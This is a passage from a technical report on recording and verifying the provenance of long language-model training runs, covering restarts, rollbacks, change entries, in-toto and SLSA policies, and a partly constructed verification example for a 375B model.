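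| Fixing the code | No | If listed | Yes |
| Switching to a new data mixture | No, unless the original configuration scheduled it | If listed | Yes |
| Resetting the optimizer | No | If listed | Yes |
| Averaging checkpoints | No | Only with an exception for merges | Only with an exception for merges |
| Reinitialising a layer | No | No | No |

Replacing a machine is the easiest case because neither the training state nor the configuration depends on which machines run the job. ByteDance keeps standby machines that have already passed health checks, so only a few machines change after a failure.

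Switching to a different type of processor can affect training. *Every FLOP Counts* describes pre-training Ling on five hardware configurations. Before moving the job, the engineers checked that basic operations gave consistent results, but the loss still converged differently. They had to correct differences in larger components, such as the code that routes tokens to parts of the model. A new processor type also needs different low-level software, which changes the container's digest.

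Changing the number of machines changes the configuration and may require converting the checkpoint to a different number of shards. It also changes how the processors group their partial results when adding them up, which can alter the rounding. Changing the layout on the same machines has a similar effect. The 375B model's training changed layout when texts reached 512,000 tokens in mid-training, because the processors had to split each text into four parts.

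A lower learning rate fails the exact definition only if the original schedule did not call for it. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents supervise reinforcement learning. After repeated numerical failures in one job, the agents cut the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.000002 and resumed from a checkpoint. The original schedule did not include that drop, so it fails the definition.

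Under the exact definition, the verdict therefore depends on whether anyone changed the plan, even though conditions can vary a great deal within a plan. Two developers could train on identical data at identical learning rates and get different verdicts, because one wrote a switch of data into the original configuration and the other edited the file at the time of the switch.

Code changes are common. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts to adjust code or data over three months on ByteDance's platform, 17.3% of all recorded incidents. Many were meant only to make training faster. After such a change, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back a few steps and check that the new losses match the old ones bit for bit. A match is good evidence that the change was harmless over those steps, and a developer could attach it to the record, but the code's digest is still different.

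Other fixes change what the model learns. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the agents repaired the program that grades the model's answers, which changed which answers earned a reward. A list that permits "bug fixes" would cover both this repair and a change that speeds up a calculation, so a useful list has to be more specific.

Mitra's results show why resetting the optimizer belongs on the list. Discarding AdamW's averages at frequent short breaks and gradually raising the learning rate after each one increased the language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 24.9 to 25.6. A single reset in a long run would probably matter less.

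An average of several checkpoints has different weights from any of its parents, so it fails all three definitions as written. A verifier can add an exception for a merge whose record names every parent and its share of the average. There should be no such exception for reinitialising a layer, because that discards part of what the model has learned. This can happen in practice, since *Interactive Training* (2025) describes software with a command for reinitialising a layer in the middle of a job.

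### Ling's deferred data

When Ling's training system skips an update after a loss spike, the order of the data changes without a rollback. *Every FLOP Counts* gives two accounts of what happens to the skipped data. In one section, it returns at random in later batches, and in another, the system saves it and retries the step. At Ling's largest batch size, 8,960 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, each skipped update involves roughly 37 million tokens, so a record should specify which procedure the job followed.

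If this rule was in the code from the beginning, applying it changes neither the code nor the configuration. The job can then meet the exact definition, as long as its checkpoints include any data still waiting to go back in. Otherwise a restart would lose that data, and the next segment would not start with the full training state. If the developers added the rule partway through, they changed the code.

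Gan and Ghodsi's lattice hash, which ignores order, could help check that every deferred example went back in. If they all did, the total at the end of the run should match the planned total.

Ling's developers also adjusted the data mixture several times, raising the share of high-quality text and removing examples on which the loss did not fall. These adjustments changed which data the model trained on, as well as the order. Under the exact definition, the run does not count as the same run after such a change unless the original configuration had scheduled it.

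### The boundary between K2-Horizon's two phases

The 375B model's pre-training changed in several ways at once after step 210,000 of phase 1.

| Item | End of phase 1 | Start of phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final phase 1 weights | The same |
| Optimizer state | AdamW's averages from phase 1 | Discarded |
| Step counter | 210,000 | Restarted at 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00014 | Began near zero and returned to 0.00014 over 1,000 steps |
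| Data mixture | Original | More web text, and less source code in favour of worked reasoning about code |
| Architecture, batch size and weight decay | Original settings | The same |

The boundary meets the weights-only definition but not the exact one. It meets the declared definition only if the list signed before phase 2 began included the optimizer reset and the other changes in the table. *K2-Horizon* documents these changes, but it appeared after training, so it can't show what the team had declared beforehand.

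The optimizer reset may be the least important of these changes in the long run. In this model, AdamW's two averages keep 90% and 95% of their previous values at each step, so after 90 steps the phase 1 values would have made up less than 1% of either average even if the team had kept them. The reset still affected the first updates, and those changed the starting point for everything after them. But the new data mixture shaped all 240,000 steps of phase 2, or about 8 trillion tokens, so a verifier who asked only about the optimizer would miss the larger change.

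Calling phase 2 a separate run could also mislead readers into thinking it was the model's whole history, when it started from weights already trained on 7 trillion tokens. The graph should connect the two phases and mark the boundary as a change.

### Restarts and interventions

*K2-Horizon* distinguishes routine automatic restarts from interventions, which are deliberate human changes. That distinction is a sensible starting point for deciding which breaks need an explanation. A routine restart needs only the ordinary segment record, while an intervention also needs a change entry, a signed statement of what changed and why.

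A restart counts as an intervention only if something changed, and whether it was manual or automatic is a poor guide to that. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of pre-training on 504 GPUs, reports that 17 of 21 recoveries were manual. Their median downtime was 3.3 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for the four automatic ones. An engineer who relaunches a job with the same settings has restarted it manually without intervening in the run.

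Conversely, an automatic restart can change the code. ByteDance's system holds non-urgent updates until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, and then installs them while the job is down. The segment record could correctly list "hardware fault" as the reason for stopping even though the next segment used new code. If restarting doesn't fix a problem, the system can also automatically go back to an earlier version of the code. These rollbacks resolved 9.2% of failures across 19 large jobs.

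AI agents also complicate the word "human". In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, agents made 20 changes to a training job, 17 of them without stopping it. Under a strict reading of K2-Horizon's definition, none of the 20 would count as an intervention, but the same changes made by a human engineer would.

The launcher should therefore require a change entry whenever the code, configuration or data differs from the previous segment's, or when the new segment discards part of the state. The entry can record whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI agent decided on the change.

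### Recording a deliberate change

A change entry needs the digests of the old and new configurations, the approver and the reason. If the code changes, the entry also needs the old and new code digests. It should identify the parent checkpoint, the step at which the change takes effect and any training state that the next segment discards.

An entry for K2-Horizon's phase boundary might look like this:

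```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "new-config", "digest": {"sha256": "e2b7..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:training-change:v0",
  "predicate": {
    "parentWeights": {"sha256": "61fa..."},
    "oldConfig": {"sha256": "a90d..."},
    "newConfig": {"sha256": "e2b7..."},
    "takesEffect": {"phase": 2, "step": 1},
    "stateDiscarded": ["optimizer", "step", "random", "data-position"],
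    "changes": ["data-mixture", "learning-rate-warmup"],
    "decidedBy": "human",
    "approver": "pre-training lead",
    "reason": "planned move to updated data mixture"
  }
}
```

The changes come from *K2-Horizon*, but the digests, the approver and the stated reason are invented. The new configuration file is the artifact listed as the subject of the in-toto statement. No published format appears to cover this kind of entry.

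The two digests show that the configuration changed, but a verifier needs both files to see how. The `changes` field summarizes the changes for verifiers who don't have the files. It should use a fixed vocabulary so that software can compare it with the list of permitted changes. The commands in *Interactive Training* are a useful model because they are specific. One updates the optimizer and states the new learning rate, and another changes the proportions of a data mixture. A list could permit the first only if the new learning rate is within a stated range.

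The approver should sign the entry with a different key from the launcher's. The launcher can then refuse to start a segment with a new configuration until it has a valid entry, and include the entry's hash in the segment record. Since a signature doesn't prove when it was made, a developer who wants to show that approval came before the segment started should also submit the entry's hash to a log that someone else runs.

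When an AI agent makes the decision, the entry should name the model and the person who authorised it to act. Tang and colleagues' system divides responsibility suitably. Researchers set the permitted scope and control the objectives, any additional data sources and the budget, while the agents approve individual changes within those limits. For each change, the system records what happened, where it took effect, what effect the agents expected and how to recover. It also checks that the running job has adopted the new setting, which is worth copying because an approved change can fail to take effect.

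Changing a running job does not start a new segment. If the record listed only the configuration at the start, two neighbouring segments could appear to match even though someone had changed the learning rate between them and then changed it back. The segment record should therefore list each change with its step, and the verifier should apply the chosen definition at that step as if a new segment had started. Saving a checkpoint just before the change would also let someone test the parts before and after it separately.

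### Choosing a definition

The exact definition suits reproduction because someone can follow one plan from start to finish. Reproduction is still possible if the plan changed, but whoever repeats the run has to apply every change entry at the right step.

For an audit, the declared definition is usually better. An auditor typically wants to know whether the developer trained on undisclosed data or altered the run without approval, and a permitted code update needn't count against the run. The auditor should also examine the list of permitted changes, since a developer could make it broad enough to permit almost any change.

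The weights-only definition is the right one for licensing and lineage, with an exception for merges. If a licence covers a model and anything derived from it, a developer shouldn't be able to escape the licence by resetting the optimizer and calling the next segment a new run. Similarly, someone tracing whether a disputed dataset contributed to the final weights should be able to follow the run past an optimizer reset.

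None of the definitions would work well as a universal rule. Under the exact definition, ByteDance's updates to code and data would split a three-month training job into about 20 runs and a one-month job into more than 30. Those updates helped the two jobs use their hardware 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficiently as at the start, so a rule that penalised them would discourage useful engineering. The weights-only definition is too broad, because if another company fine-tuned the released 375B model, its work would count as part of the K2 Team's run.

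The best argument for a universal rule is that developers could otherwise choose the loosest definition after the fact. They can avoid suspicion of this by naming the definition and signing the list before training starts. Each connection in the graph can also carry a label for the strictest definition it meets, so a verifier with a different purpose can apply another definition to the same records.

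## Writing a policy when the number of segments is unknown

A verifier needs a policy to decide which segment records to accept. An in-toto layout can't list the segments in advance, because nobody knows how many there will be. The in-toto specification (2023) also requires every step to have a unique name, and a link counts towards a step only if it carries the step's name.

### Three links for one step

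An obvious shortcut is to define one step, "train", and file every segment's link under it. Suppose a run has three segments:

| Link | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | ckpt-500 |
| B | ckpt-500 | ckpt-1000 |
| C | ckpt-1000 | ckpt-1500 |

The step in the layout could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "train",
  "threshold": 1,
  "pubkeys": ["launcher-key"],
  "expected_materials": [["ALLOW", "ckpt-*"], ["DISALLOW", "*"]],
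  "expected_products": [["CREATE", "ckpt-*"], ["DISALLOW", "*"]]
}
```

in-toto builds a link's file name from the step's name and the beginning of the signer's key identifier. If the launcher signs all three links with one key, they all get the same file name, and C's link overwrites the other two. The verifier then finds one valid link, which meets the threshold, and accepts the run even though the links for two of its three segments are missing.

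If the launcher uses a different key for each segment and the layout lists all three keys, the links survive, but verification fails. in-toto's Go software treats links for the same step as repeated reports of the same work. It compares their materials and products, and stops with an error if they "have different artifacts", as A and B do. The threshold of one doesn't prevent this, because the software compares all the valid links, including any beyond the threshold.

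A rule that refers back to its own step doesn't help either. `MATCH ckpt-* WITH PRODUCTS FROM train` looks for the parent among the products of the single link that the software keeps for "train". For B, it looks for ckpt-500 among B's own products, which don't include it.

Layouts can have blanks that the verifier fills in later, but according to the in-toto documentation (2021), the blanks can only stand for text in artifact rules and commands. They can't add steps.

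### Numbering the steps after the run

The simplest solution is to give each segment its own step and sign the layout once training ends. The launcher numbers the segments as they start and puts each segment's number in its link's name. Because in-toto doesn't tie links to a particular layout, a later layout can use links that the launcher signed months earlier.

```json
"steps": [
  {"name": "train-001",
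   "expected_materials": [["DISALLOW", "ckpt-*"]]},
  {"name": "train-002",
   "expected_materials": [
     ["MATCH", "ckpt-500", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "train-001"],
     ["DISALLOW", "ckpt-*"]]},
  {"name": "train-003",
   "expected_materials": [
     ["MATCH", "ckpt-500", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "train-001"],
     ["DISALLOW", "ckpt-*"]]}
]
```

This excerpt omits the keys and the product rules. The third segment rolls back to ckpt-500, so its rule refers to "train-001", not "train-002". Without the `DISALLOW` lines, a checkpoint of unknown origin would pass, because in-toto allows any artifact that no rule has dealt with. `MATCH` looks artifacts up by name before it compares digests, so each segment must list its parent checkpoint under the name that checkpoint had as an output.

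A script could generate such a layout from the provenance graph in seconds. But a developer who writes the policy after seeing the history can make it fit any history. A pass then shows that the links are consistent with one another, but not that the run followed a plan. To limit this, the developer could sign a template before training that lists the permitted keys and the rules for each segment. The verifier could then check that the final layout consists only of repetitions of the template.

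Signing a longer layout after every segment would give an earlier commitment, but older layouts would remain valid until they expire. in-toto doesn't protect against an attacker who substitutes an old layout, and recommends a separate system, The Update Framework, to distribute the current one.

### Putting training in a sublayout

in-toto also allows whoever is responsible for a step to supply another layout in place of a link. The project owner can therefore sign a short layout before the run and leave the details of training to the training team:

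```
Project owner's layout, signed before the run
  prepare-data → train → convert

Training team's sublayout for "train", signed after the run
  train-001, train-002, ..., train-037
```

The verifier checks the sublayout and then replaces it with a summary link, which has the materials of the sublayout's first step and the products of its last step. The project owner's layout uses this summary like an ordinary link.

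The summary works badly for training because important inputs can arrive late. The 375B model switched to a new data mixture at the start of phase 2, long after the first segment. A rule in the top layout that all training data must come from "prepare-data" would check only the data in the first segment. The training team could fix this by starting the sublayout with a step that lists every dataset in the run and requiring later steps to match that list. The team also has to put the segment that wrote the final checkpoint last, even if an abandoned branch ended later.

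The project owner's layout now commits to something in advance, but the training team still writes its own policy after the fact.

Because sublayouts can contain sublayouts, a fixed template could handle any number of segments. Each segment would get a layout with two steps, "history" and "train". The "history" step would hold the previous segment's layout, and "train" would have to start from one of the products of "history". in-toto's documentation doesn't describe this use, and nobody appears to have tested it. Each level adds a directory such as `history.3fa94c1b/` to the file path, so Linux's usual path limit of 4,096 characters would allow only about 240 segments. The verifier would have to check separately that every layout follows the template, because in-toto lets the signer of a sublayout choose its contents.

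### One rule for every segment

A recursive rule avoids listing the segments at all. It accepts a checkpoint c if c is the approved initialisation, or if an acceptable segment wrote it from acceptable parents:

ok(c) = start(c) ∨ ∃s [s wrote c ∧ valid(s) ∧ ∀p (s read p ⇒ ok(p))].

The policy only has to define start(c) and valid(s). In an invented notation, it might be:

```yaml
start: "sha256:04be..."
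segment:
  signedBy: "launcher-key"
  predicateType: "urn:example:training-segment:v0"
  data: ["sha256:27f8..."]
  stateLoaded: "full"
  parents: "apply this rule again"
```

Suppose segment A writes checkpoint 500, B continues from it and fails, and C restarts from 500 and writes the final checkpoint. The verifier checks C, finds that it read 500, checks A, and stops at the initialisation. It doesn't check B, because B isn't an ancestor of the final checkpoint. If a merge averages four checkpoints, all four have to pass.

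The developer can sign this policy before training, and it applies to a run with any number of segments. It can also include the chosen definition of what counts as one run, for instance by listing the permitted changes. However, neither in-toto's layouts nor SLSA appears to offer a recursive rule of this kind, so someone has to write a custom verifier, and outsiders have to review it before they can rely on its results.

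### Checking each segment as it closes

The developer can also do the recursive check in steps during the run. SLSA recommends a format called a verification summary attestation, or VSA, in which a verifier signs the result of checking an artifact against a policy. The next check can rely on that result instead of repeating the work.

A guest post from SLSA (2025) demonstrates this with a JavaScript package. The policy has three steps: source, build and release. The source step accepts a summary from a named verifier instead of re-examining the code's history. The build step must then use the commit that the summary covers.

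A training policy could do the same with two steps:

```yaml
steps:
  - name: "parent"
    expectedProducts:
      - "CREATE ckpt-*"
      - "DISALLOW *"
    expectedPredicates:
      - predicateType: "slsa-verification-summary"
        expectedAttributes:
          - rule: "predicate.verifier.id == 'run-verifier'"
          - rule: "predicate.verificationResult == 'PASSED'"
  - name: "segment"
    expectedMaterials:
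      - "MATCH ckpt-* WITH PRODUCTS FROM parent"
      - "DISALLOW ckpt-*"
    expectedPredicates:
      - predicateType: "urn:example:training-segment:v0"
        expectedAttributes:
          - rule: "predicate.stateLoaded == 'full'"
```

The example shortens the identifiers and leaves out the keys and the rules for data and code. The launcher starts a segment only if its parent has a summary. When the segment ends, the verifier applies the policy and issues summaries for the new checkpoints. The same two steps work for every segment, as long as the developer first obtains a summary for the initialised model. A merge needs a variant with one step for each parent.

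Early checks address a known weakness in in-toto. The most severe issue reported in X41 D-Sec's *Source Code Audit on the in-toto Framework* (2023) is that people performing a step can't use in-toto to verify the intermediate files they receive, so an attacker's change can go unnoticed until the final verification. A training cluster might spend weeks building on a bad checkpoint before anyone noticed. in-toto's specification permits custom checks partway through but leaves the details to adopters. In a release process described by SLSA (2025), for example, a policy engine called AMPEL has to approve the commit's source attestations before any later step can run.

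The main drawback is that everyone who relies on a summary has to trust the verifier that issued it, so an outsider gains little if the developer runs the verifier. But the summaries in the guest post list the digests of the policy and of the attestations behind each verdict, so an outsider can repeat the check if the developer keeps the full records.

Some details also need adjusting for training. The guest post's software rejects summaries older than a set age (24 hours in the post's example), but a rollback may return to a checkpoint that is days old. If the verifier later discovers that an early record was false, every summary that depends on it will still show "PASSED", and the developer then has to find and withdraw those summaries.

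| Approach | Policy signed before the run? | Software available? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | No | Yes | The policy can fit any history |
| Sublayout | Only the top layout | Yes | The summary link hides later inputs |
| Recursive rule | Yes | No | Custom verifier |
| Summary for each segment | Yes | Prototype | Trust in the verifier that issues summaries |

For a long run, it is probably best to issue summaries during training and have an outside verifier apply the recursive rule to the whole graph at the end. The summaries catch problems early, and the final verdict doesn't depend on them. A developer who can use only in-toto's established tools should choose a sublayout, with a template signed before training.

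### ITE-10 and ITE-11

The two-step policy above isn't valid in a standard layout, which accepts only links as evidence for a step. It relies on two proposals to change the specification, in-toto Enhancement (ITE) 10, "Supporting Contextual in-toto Attestations in Layouts", and ITE-11, "Verifying Attributes in in-toto Attestations".

ITE-10 lets a step require other predicate types, such as SLSA provenance or a custom segment record. These formats store their inputs in different fields, so the verifier needs to know where to look in each one. In August 2025, Melara (2025) proposed a revision with selectors, which let the layout's author specify where the materials and products are. For a segment record, the selectors could point to the predicate's `materials` and the statement's subject.

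The revision also limits each step to one predicate type to simplify layouts and verifiers. A segment record and the change entry that authorises its new configuration would therefore need separate steps. Melara based these changes on case studies of verifying attestations and first presented them at an industry conference earlier that year.

in-toto's *ITE-11* adds rules about the fields inside an attestation. In the two-step policy, the line that requires `stateLoaded` to be "full" is such a rule. An example in in-toto's *attestation-verifier* (2023), the prototype software for both proposals, requires a test report to have a "PASSED" result and an empty list of failed tests.

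These additions would make segment records much easier to check, since a standard layout can't be used to check the data position or the parts of the checkpoint that a job loaded. But they don't help when the number of segments is unknown, because the author still has to name every step in advance. The two-step policy therefore applies to one segment at a time.

The software's documentation also rules out production use, and in-toto still labelled it a prototype in July 2026. *in-toto policies*, which describes an experimental alternative, calls parts of the two proposals "hacky" and argues that the gap between attestations and layouts requires a complete redesign.

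### Witness and Archivista

Witness, another in-toto project, creates attestations and checks them against its own policy format. The *Policy schema* documentation for cilock, a separate tool that uses the same format, describes a policy as a set of named steps. Each step lists the trusted signers, the required attestations and, in a field called `artifactsFrom`, the earlier steps that its materials must come from. A step can also contain rules in Rego, a policy language. The verifier applies each rule to a single attestation, so a rule can check a segment's configuration but can't compare it with the parent segment's.

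A training policy might try to describe every segment with a step that refers to itself:

```json
"train": {
  "name": "train",
  "artifactsFrom": ["init", "train"]
}
```

This would work if a segment's parent could come from either the initialisation or an earlier segment. cilock's documentation is inconsistent on this point. The field's description requires a match with "every step listed", but the description of the checking process requires one with "any step". Under the stricter reading, the policy would reject ordinary segments. The documentation also doesn't explain whether a step can refer to itself, or how the verifier joins several records for the same step. A developer should test these cases before relying on Witness for a long run.

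Witness finds records more flexibly. According to in-toto's *go-witness*, verification starts from the artifact's digest, uses attestations from disk or Archivista, and returns a SLSA verification summary.

in-toto's *Archivista* is a database for signed attestations that indexes them by the digests of their subjects. To find out which segment wrote a checkpoint, a user can search for its digest, using the command in cilock's *Store attestations in Archivista*:

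```
archivistactl search sha256:9a41...
```

A recursive verifier could repeat this search automatically for each parent.

Searching forwards, from a checkpoint to the segments that read it, is harder because a segment lists its parent among its materials, which the index doesn't cover. Adding the parent to the segment's subjects, as Archivista's documentation suggests for inputs such as a source commit, would create a loop in the graph. A better solution is for the launcher to sign a separate short statement whenever a job loads a checkpoint, with the checkpoint as its subject and the job identifier in its predicate. A search would then find every job that read the checkpoint, including those on abandoned branches. For a few thousand records, a small script that reads all of them would work just as well.

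### Policies should be monotonic

A developer who supplies the records can also hold some back. in-toto therefore encourages monotonic policies, in which deleting an attestation can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. If R is a set of records and R′ contains all of R and possibly more, then

accept(R) ⇒ accept(R′).

For example, a policy should require an attestation that a scan found no vulnerabilities. If it instead rejected software based on a report of vulnerabilities, an attacker could get past it by deleting the report.

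The "train" step with three keys breaks this rule. The Go implementation of in-toto rejects the three links because they differ, but accepts the run if someone deletes two of them.

The table gives two examples of how to rewrite a training policy.

| Not monotonic | Monotonic |
|---|---|
| Reject if any record shows training on a banned dataset | Require a closing record and a full record for every segment on its list, each showing only permitted data |
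| Reject if there are more than 100 records of abandoned branches | Require a closing record that gives the number of abandoned branches as 100 or fewer |

Under the rules on the right, deleting a required record causes a rejection. These rules still depend on the closing record being complete, which the verifier has to establish separately.

Some useful checks can't be monotonic. If two records list the same checkpoint node as an output, the verifier should reject the graph, but deleting either record removes the conflict. The same applies to a segment record that the closing record doesn't list. The verifier should still run these checks because a conflict is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it shouldn't treat the absence of conflicts as evidence that the developer has supplied every record.

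### Levels don't carry over from the parent

A SLSA level covers a single build and doesn't depend on the levels of the artifact's dependencies. A parent checkpoint is a dependency of the segment that loads it. If a developer trains a model for 80,000 steps on an unprotected machine and then for the last 1,000 on a level 3 platform, the final checkpoint can still have level 3.

A verifier who wants one level for the whole run should take the lowest on the accepted trajectory:

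level(run) = min {level(s) : s is an ancestor of the final model}.

SLSA does not define levels this way because developers would then have to work forward from the start of the supply chain, securing the least risky parts first. That is a good reason not to require level 3 for every library in the training container, but it does not justify exempting a parent checkpoint, which may contain nearly all of the training behind the final model. The policy should therefore set a strict minimum for checkpoints and can be more lenient with libraries. Google's *How to SLSA Part 2* (2022) gives an example of a policy with separate minimums, level 3 for the package and level 2 for its dependencies.

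In the two-step policy, the "parent" step needs one more rule:

```yaml
- rule: "'SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3' in predicate.verifiedLevels"
```

This covers the whole history only if the verifier applied the same rule to every earlier segment. Otherwise, a summary issued under a weaker policy could let an unprotected checkpoint into the chain. The verifier should compare the policy digest in the parent's summary with a list of accepted policies. A policy file can't contain its own digest, so the verifier has to supply that list separately.

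## Checking the record from the final model back to the start

A verifier who has the final model, the signed records and a policy can reconstruct a run by working backwards from the model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the closest published procedure. After every training step, the system adds a signed record to a chain. The record contains short fingerprints of the data and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. The verifier confirms that the final checkpoint belongs to the chain and that each step began with the weights and optimizer state that the previous step ended with. Training a 2-billion-weight model took up to 1.19 times as long with this system as without it.

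The system does not support restarts or rollbacks. The verifier allows one attempt for each single-use number and rejects any attempt that stops early. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could keep restarting until the random checks happened to miss every false step. K2-Horizon's 375B model restarted 30 times and rolled back three times during mid-training alone, so the verifier would have rejected its training run at the first interruption.

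The procedure below makes the same comparison, but between segments instead of steps. Its early checks follow SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verifying artifacts, and the rest is a new proposal.

### The procedure

1. Hash the final model's files. If they are copies converted for release, use the conversion's record to find the training checkpoint they came from.
2. Find the record that lists this checkpoint as an output. It may describe a segment or a merge. If two jobs wrote identical files, use the job identifier to tell them apart.
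3. Check the record's signature, and check that the policy permits this signer.
4. Match the record's inputs. Each parent checkpoint must be an output of an earlier record, and the policy must permit the data, code, container and configuration.
5. Check that the step number, learning rate and data position continue from the parent.
6. Apply the chosen definition of one run to the join, taking account of any signed change entries.
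7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every parent until all paths reach the one starting point that the policy permits.
8. Look through all the records, including those of abandoned branches, for unexplained forks.

In pseudocode, the procedure looks like this:

```
done = {}; open = {}

check(c):
    if c.digest == policy.start or c.name in done: return
    if c.name in open: reject("loop")
    add c.name to open

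    r = find_record(c.digest, c.job)
    if r is missing: reject("checkpoint with no record")
    check_signature(r, policy.keys)
    check_inputs(r, policy)
    if r has no parents: reject("wrong starting point")

    for each parent p of r:
        check_continuity(p, r)
        check_join(p, r, policy)
        check(p)

    move c.name from open to done

check(final_checkpoint)
check_forks(all_records)
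```

A checkpoint's name combines its digest with the identifier of the job that wrote it. The `open` set holds the checkpoints on the current path, so reaching one of them again means the graph has a loop. The `done` set prevents the verifier from rechecking the same history when merges create many paths to it. For a merge, `check_continuity` compares each parent's share of the average instead of the steps and data position.

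The verifier should choose the permitted keys, because a developer who supplied both the records and the list of keys could sign with any key. SLSA recommends that verifiers set up this list in advance, with the build platform each key belongs to and the highest SLSA level they trust it for. in-toto's standard verification command uses no outside information about keys, according to its documentation, *in toto verify*, so a verifier has to check separately for revoked keys.

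In SLSA, checking dependencies recursively is optional, and verifiers are expected to stop at some point. A compiler, for example, was built by another compiler, which was built by yet another. But a checkpoint's history ends at the initialisation, so a verifier can follow every checkpoint to the start and still stop early for software libraries.

The procedure takes little compute because the verifier has to hash only the final model. The 375B model is 758 gigabytes, so hashing it takes about six minutes at 2 gigabytes per second. The other checks mostly compare digests and numbers already in the records, so they work even if the developer has deleted the intermediate checkpoints.

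### A constructed record of mid-training

*K2-Horizon* doesn't publish signed records, so the following example is partly invented. It uses the real numbers of steps, restarts and rollbacks in each stage, and the real depth of each stage's deepest rollback. The positions and causes of the breaks are invented, as is the depth of the other rollback in stage 1. The example treats the checkpoint at the end of stage 4 as the final model, although post-training followed.

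| Stage | Tokens per text | Texts per step | Steps | Restarts | Rollbacks | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 32,500 | 15 | 2 | 1 to 18 |
| 2 | 131,072 | 256 | 15,000 | 3 | 1 | 19 to 23 |
| 3 | 524,288 | 64 | 3,500 | 5 | 0 | 24 to 29 |
| 4 | 524,288 | 64 | 6,000 | 7 | 0 | 30 to 37 |

The table again assumes that each stage began as a new job. Each of the 37 segments loaded one checkpoint, so the verifier has 37 joins to check.

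| Join | Number | Steps | Training state and settings | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 30 | Goes back at most 250 steps | Full state, same settings | Continues from the parent's position |
| Rollback | 3 | Goes back more than 250 steps | Full state, with a change entry for any new setting | Returns to the parent's position, with a change entry for any skip |
| New stage | 3 | Starts from the last step of the previous stage | Change entry for the new settings and any discarded state | New data manifest and starting position |
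| Start from the average | 1 | Starts at step 1 | Weights match the merge's output | New data manifest and starting position |

For restarts and rollbacks, the verifier can calculate the expected data position. If the parent is the checkpoint at step s and each step uses b texts, the next segment should begin with text number

n = s × b + 1.

Every step in mid-training uses 33,554,432 tokens, so b falls as the texts get longer. A segment that resumes from step 10,000 of stage 1 should begin with text 10,240,001, and one that resumes from step 6,000 of stage 2 should begin with text 1,536,001. If the verifier used the stage 1 value of b in stage 2, almost every join there would appear to have a gap.

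The learning rate is a second test of whether the job went back to the right place. In stage 1, it rises to 0.00014 over 1,250 steps and then falls in a straight line to a tenth of that. If the fall lasts until the end of the stage, the rate at step s is

η(s) = 0.00014 × (1 − 0.9 × (s − 1,250) / 31,250).

If the run reaches step 11,249 and rolls back to the checkpoint at step 10,000, the training log should show a learning rate of about 0.0001047 at the next step. A rate of 0.0000997 would mean that the job restored the weights but continued the learning rate schedule from step 11,249.

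The boundaries between stages need change entries because the settings differ. From stage 1 to stage 2, the text length quadruples, and a constant in the model's encoding of word positions rises from 1 million to 10 million. From stage 2 to stage 3, the text length quadruples again, and the layout of the processors changes. Stages 3 and 4 have the same text length, position constant, batch size and peak learning rate, so a change of data would be easiest to miss between them. The verifier should compare the digests of those two stages' data manifests.

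Mid-training started from the average of four pre-training checkpoints. A verifier checking only mid-training can name this average as the permitted starting point. To check the full history, the verifier follows the merge back to all four parents, then continues to the initialisation. Averaging four sets of weights doesn't produce an optimizer state, so the record of the first mid-training segment should show where its optimizer state came from or that the state was initialised afresh.

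An in-toto link can record a merge by listing all four checkpoints among its materials, though it has no dedicated field for each checkpoint's share of the average. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* therefore overstates the problem when it argues that in-toto and SLSA can model only steps with a single parent.

### Resolving the three forks

Each rollback creates a fork, a point after which the records contain two versions of the same steps. The table shows the segments around the three forks. A prime marks the second version of a checkpoint.

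| Segment | Stage | Loaded | Last step | Saved | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 9,000 | 11,080 | 9,250 to 11,000 | Hardware fault |
| 7 | 1 | 11,000 | 11,249 | Nothing | Loss spike |
| 8 | 1 | 10,000 | 13,120 | 10,250′ to 13,000 | Hardware fault |
| 13 | 1 | 19,750 | 21,900 | 20,000 to 21,750 | Loss spike |
| 14 | 1 | 21,500 | 23,300 | 21,750′ to 23,250 | Hardware fault |
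| 20 | 2 | 4,500 | 6,100 | 4,750 to 6,000 | Hardware fault |
| 21 | 2 | 6,000 | 6,628 | 6,250 and 6,500 | Loss spike |
| 22 | 2 | 6,000 | 9,400 | 6,250′ to 9,250 | Hardware fault |

To find rollbacks, the verifier takes the previous segment's last step and subtracts the step each segment resumed from. The results are 1,249 for segment 8, 400 for segment 14 and 628 for segment 22. All are above 250, so all three segments began with a rollback. The results for segments 7 and 21 are 80 and 100, so these were ordinary restarts. Looking for checkpoints that two segments loaded would reveal only one of the three rollbacks, the fork at step 6,000 of stage 2.

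The verifier then follows both sides of each fork. One side must lead to the final model. The other must end in a signed record or stub that gives a reason for stopping. No later segment or merge on the accepted trajectory may use checkpoints from the stopped side. If the two sides differ in their data or settings, there must also be a change entry.

At the first fork, segment 6's training up to step 10,000 led to the final model, while its last 1,080 steps and all of segment 7 form the abandoned branch. If someone changed a setting at step 10,500 of segment 6, that would not affect whether the accepted trajectory counts as one run. At the second fork, the abandoned branch is the last 400 steps of segment 13. At the third, it is segment 21 and the 100 steps that segment 20 lost when it failed.

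The verifier should also check that the abandoned side stopped before the other began. If both ran at once, the developer was probably comparing two versions rather than recovering from a failure. The record should then explain how the developer chose between them.

### What a backward walk misses

The backward walk finds only the final model's ancestors. If every segment outside the table saved a checkpoint that the next one loaded, the walk visits 35 of the 37 segments, all but 7 and 21. A developer could delete the records of those two segments without affecting the walk.

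The deletions would distort the history. Without the record of segment 7, segment 8 would appear to go back 1,080 steps after a hardware fault, when it really went back 1,249 steps after a loss spike. Without the record of segment 21, segment 22 would appear to resume from the latest checkpoint after losing 100 steps, so the third rollback would look like a routine restart and the loss spike that caused it would be missing from the history.

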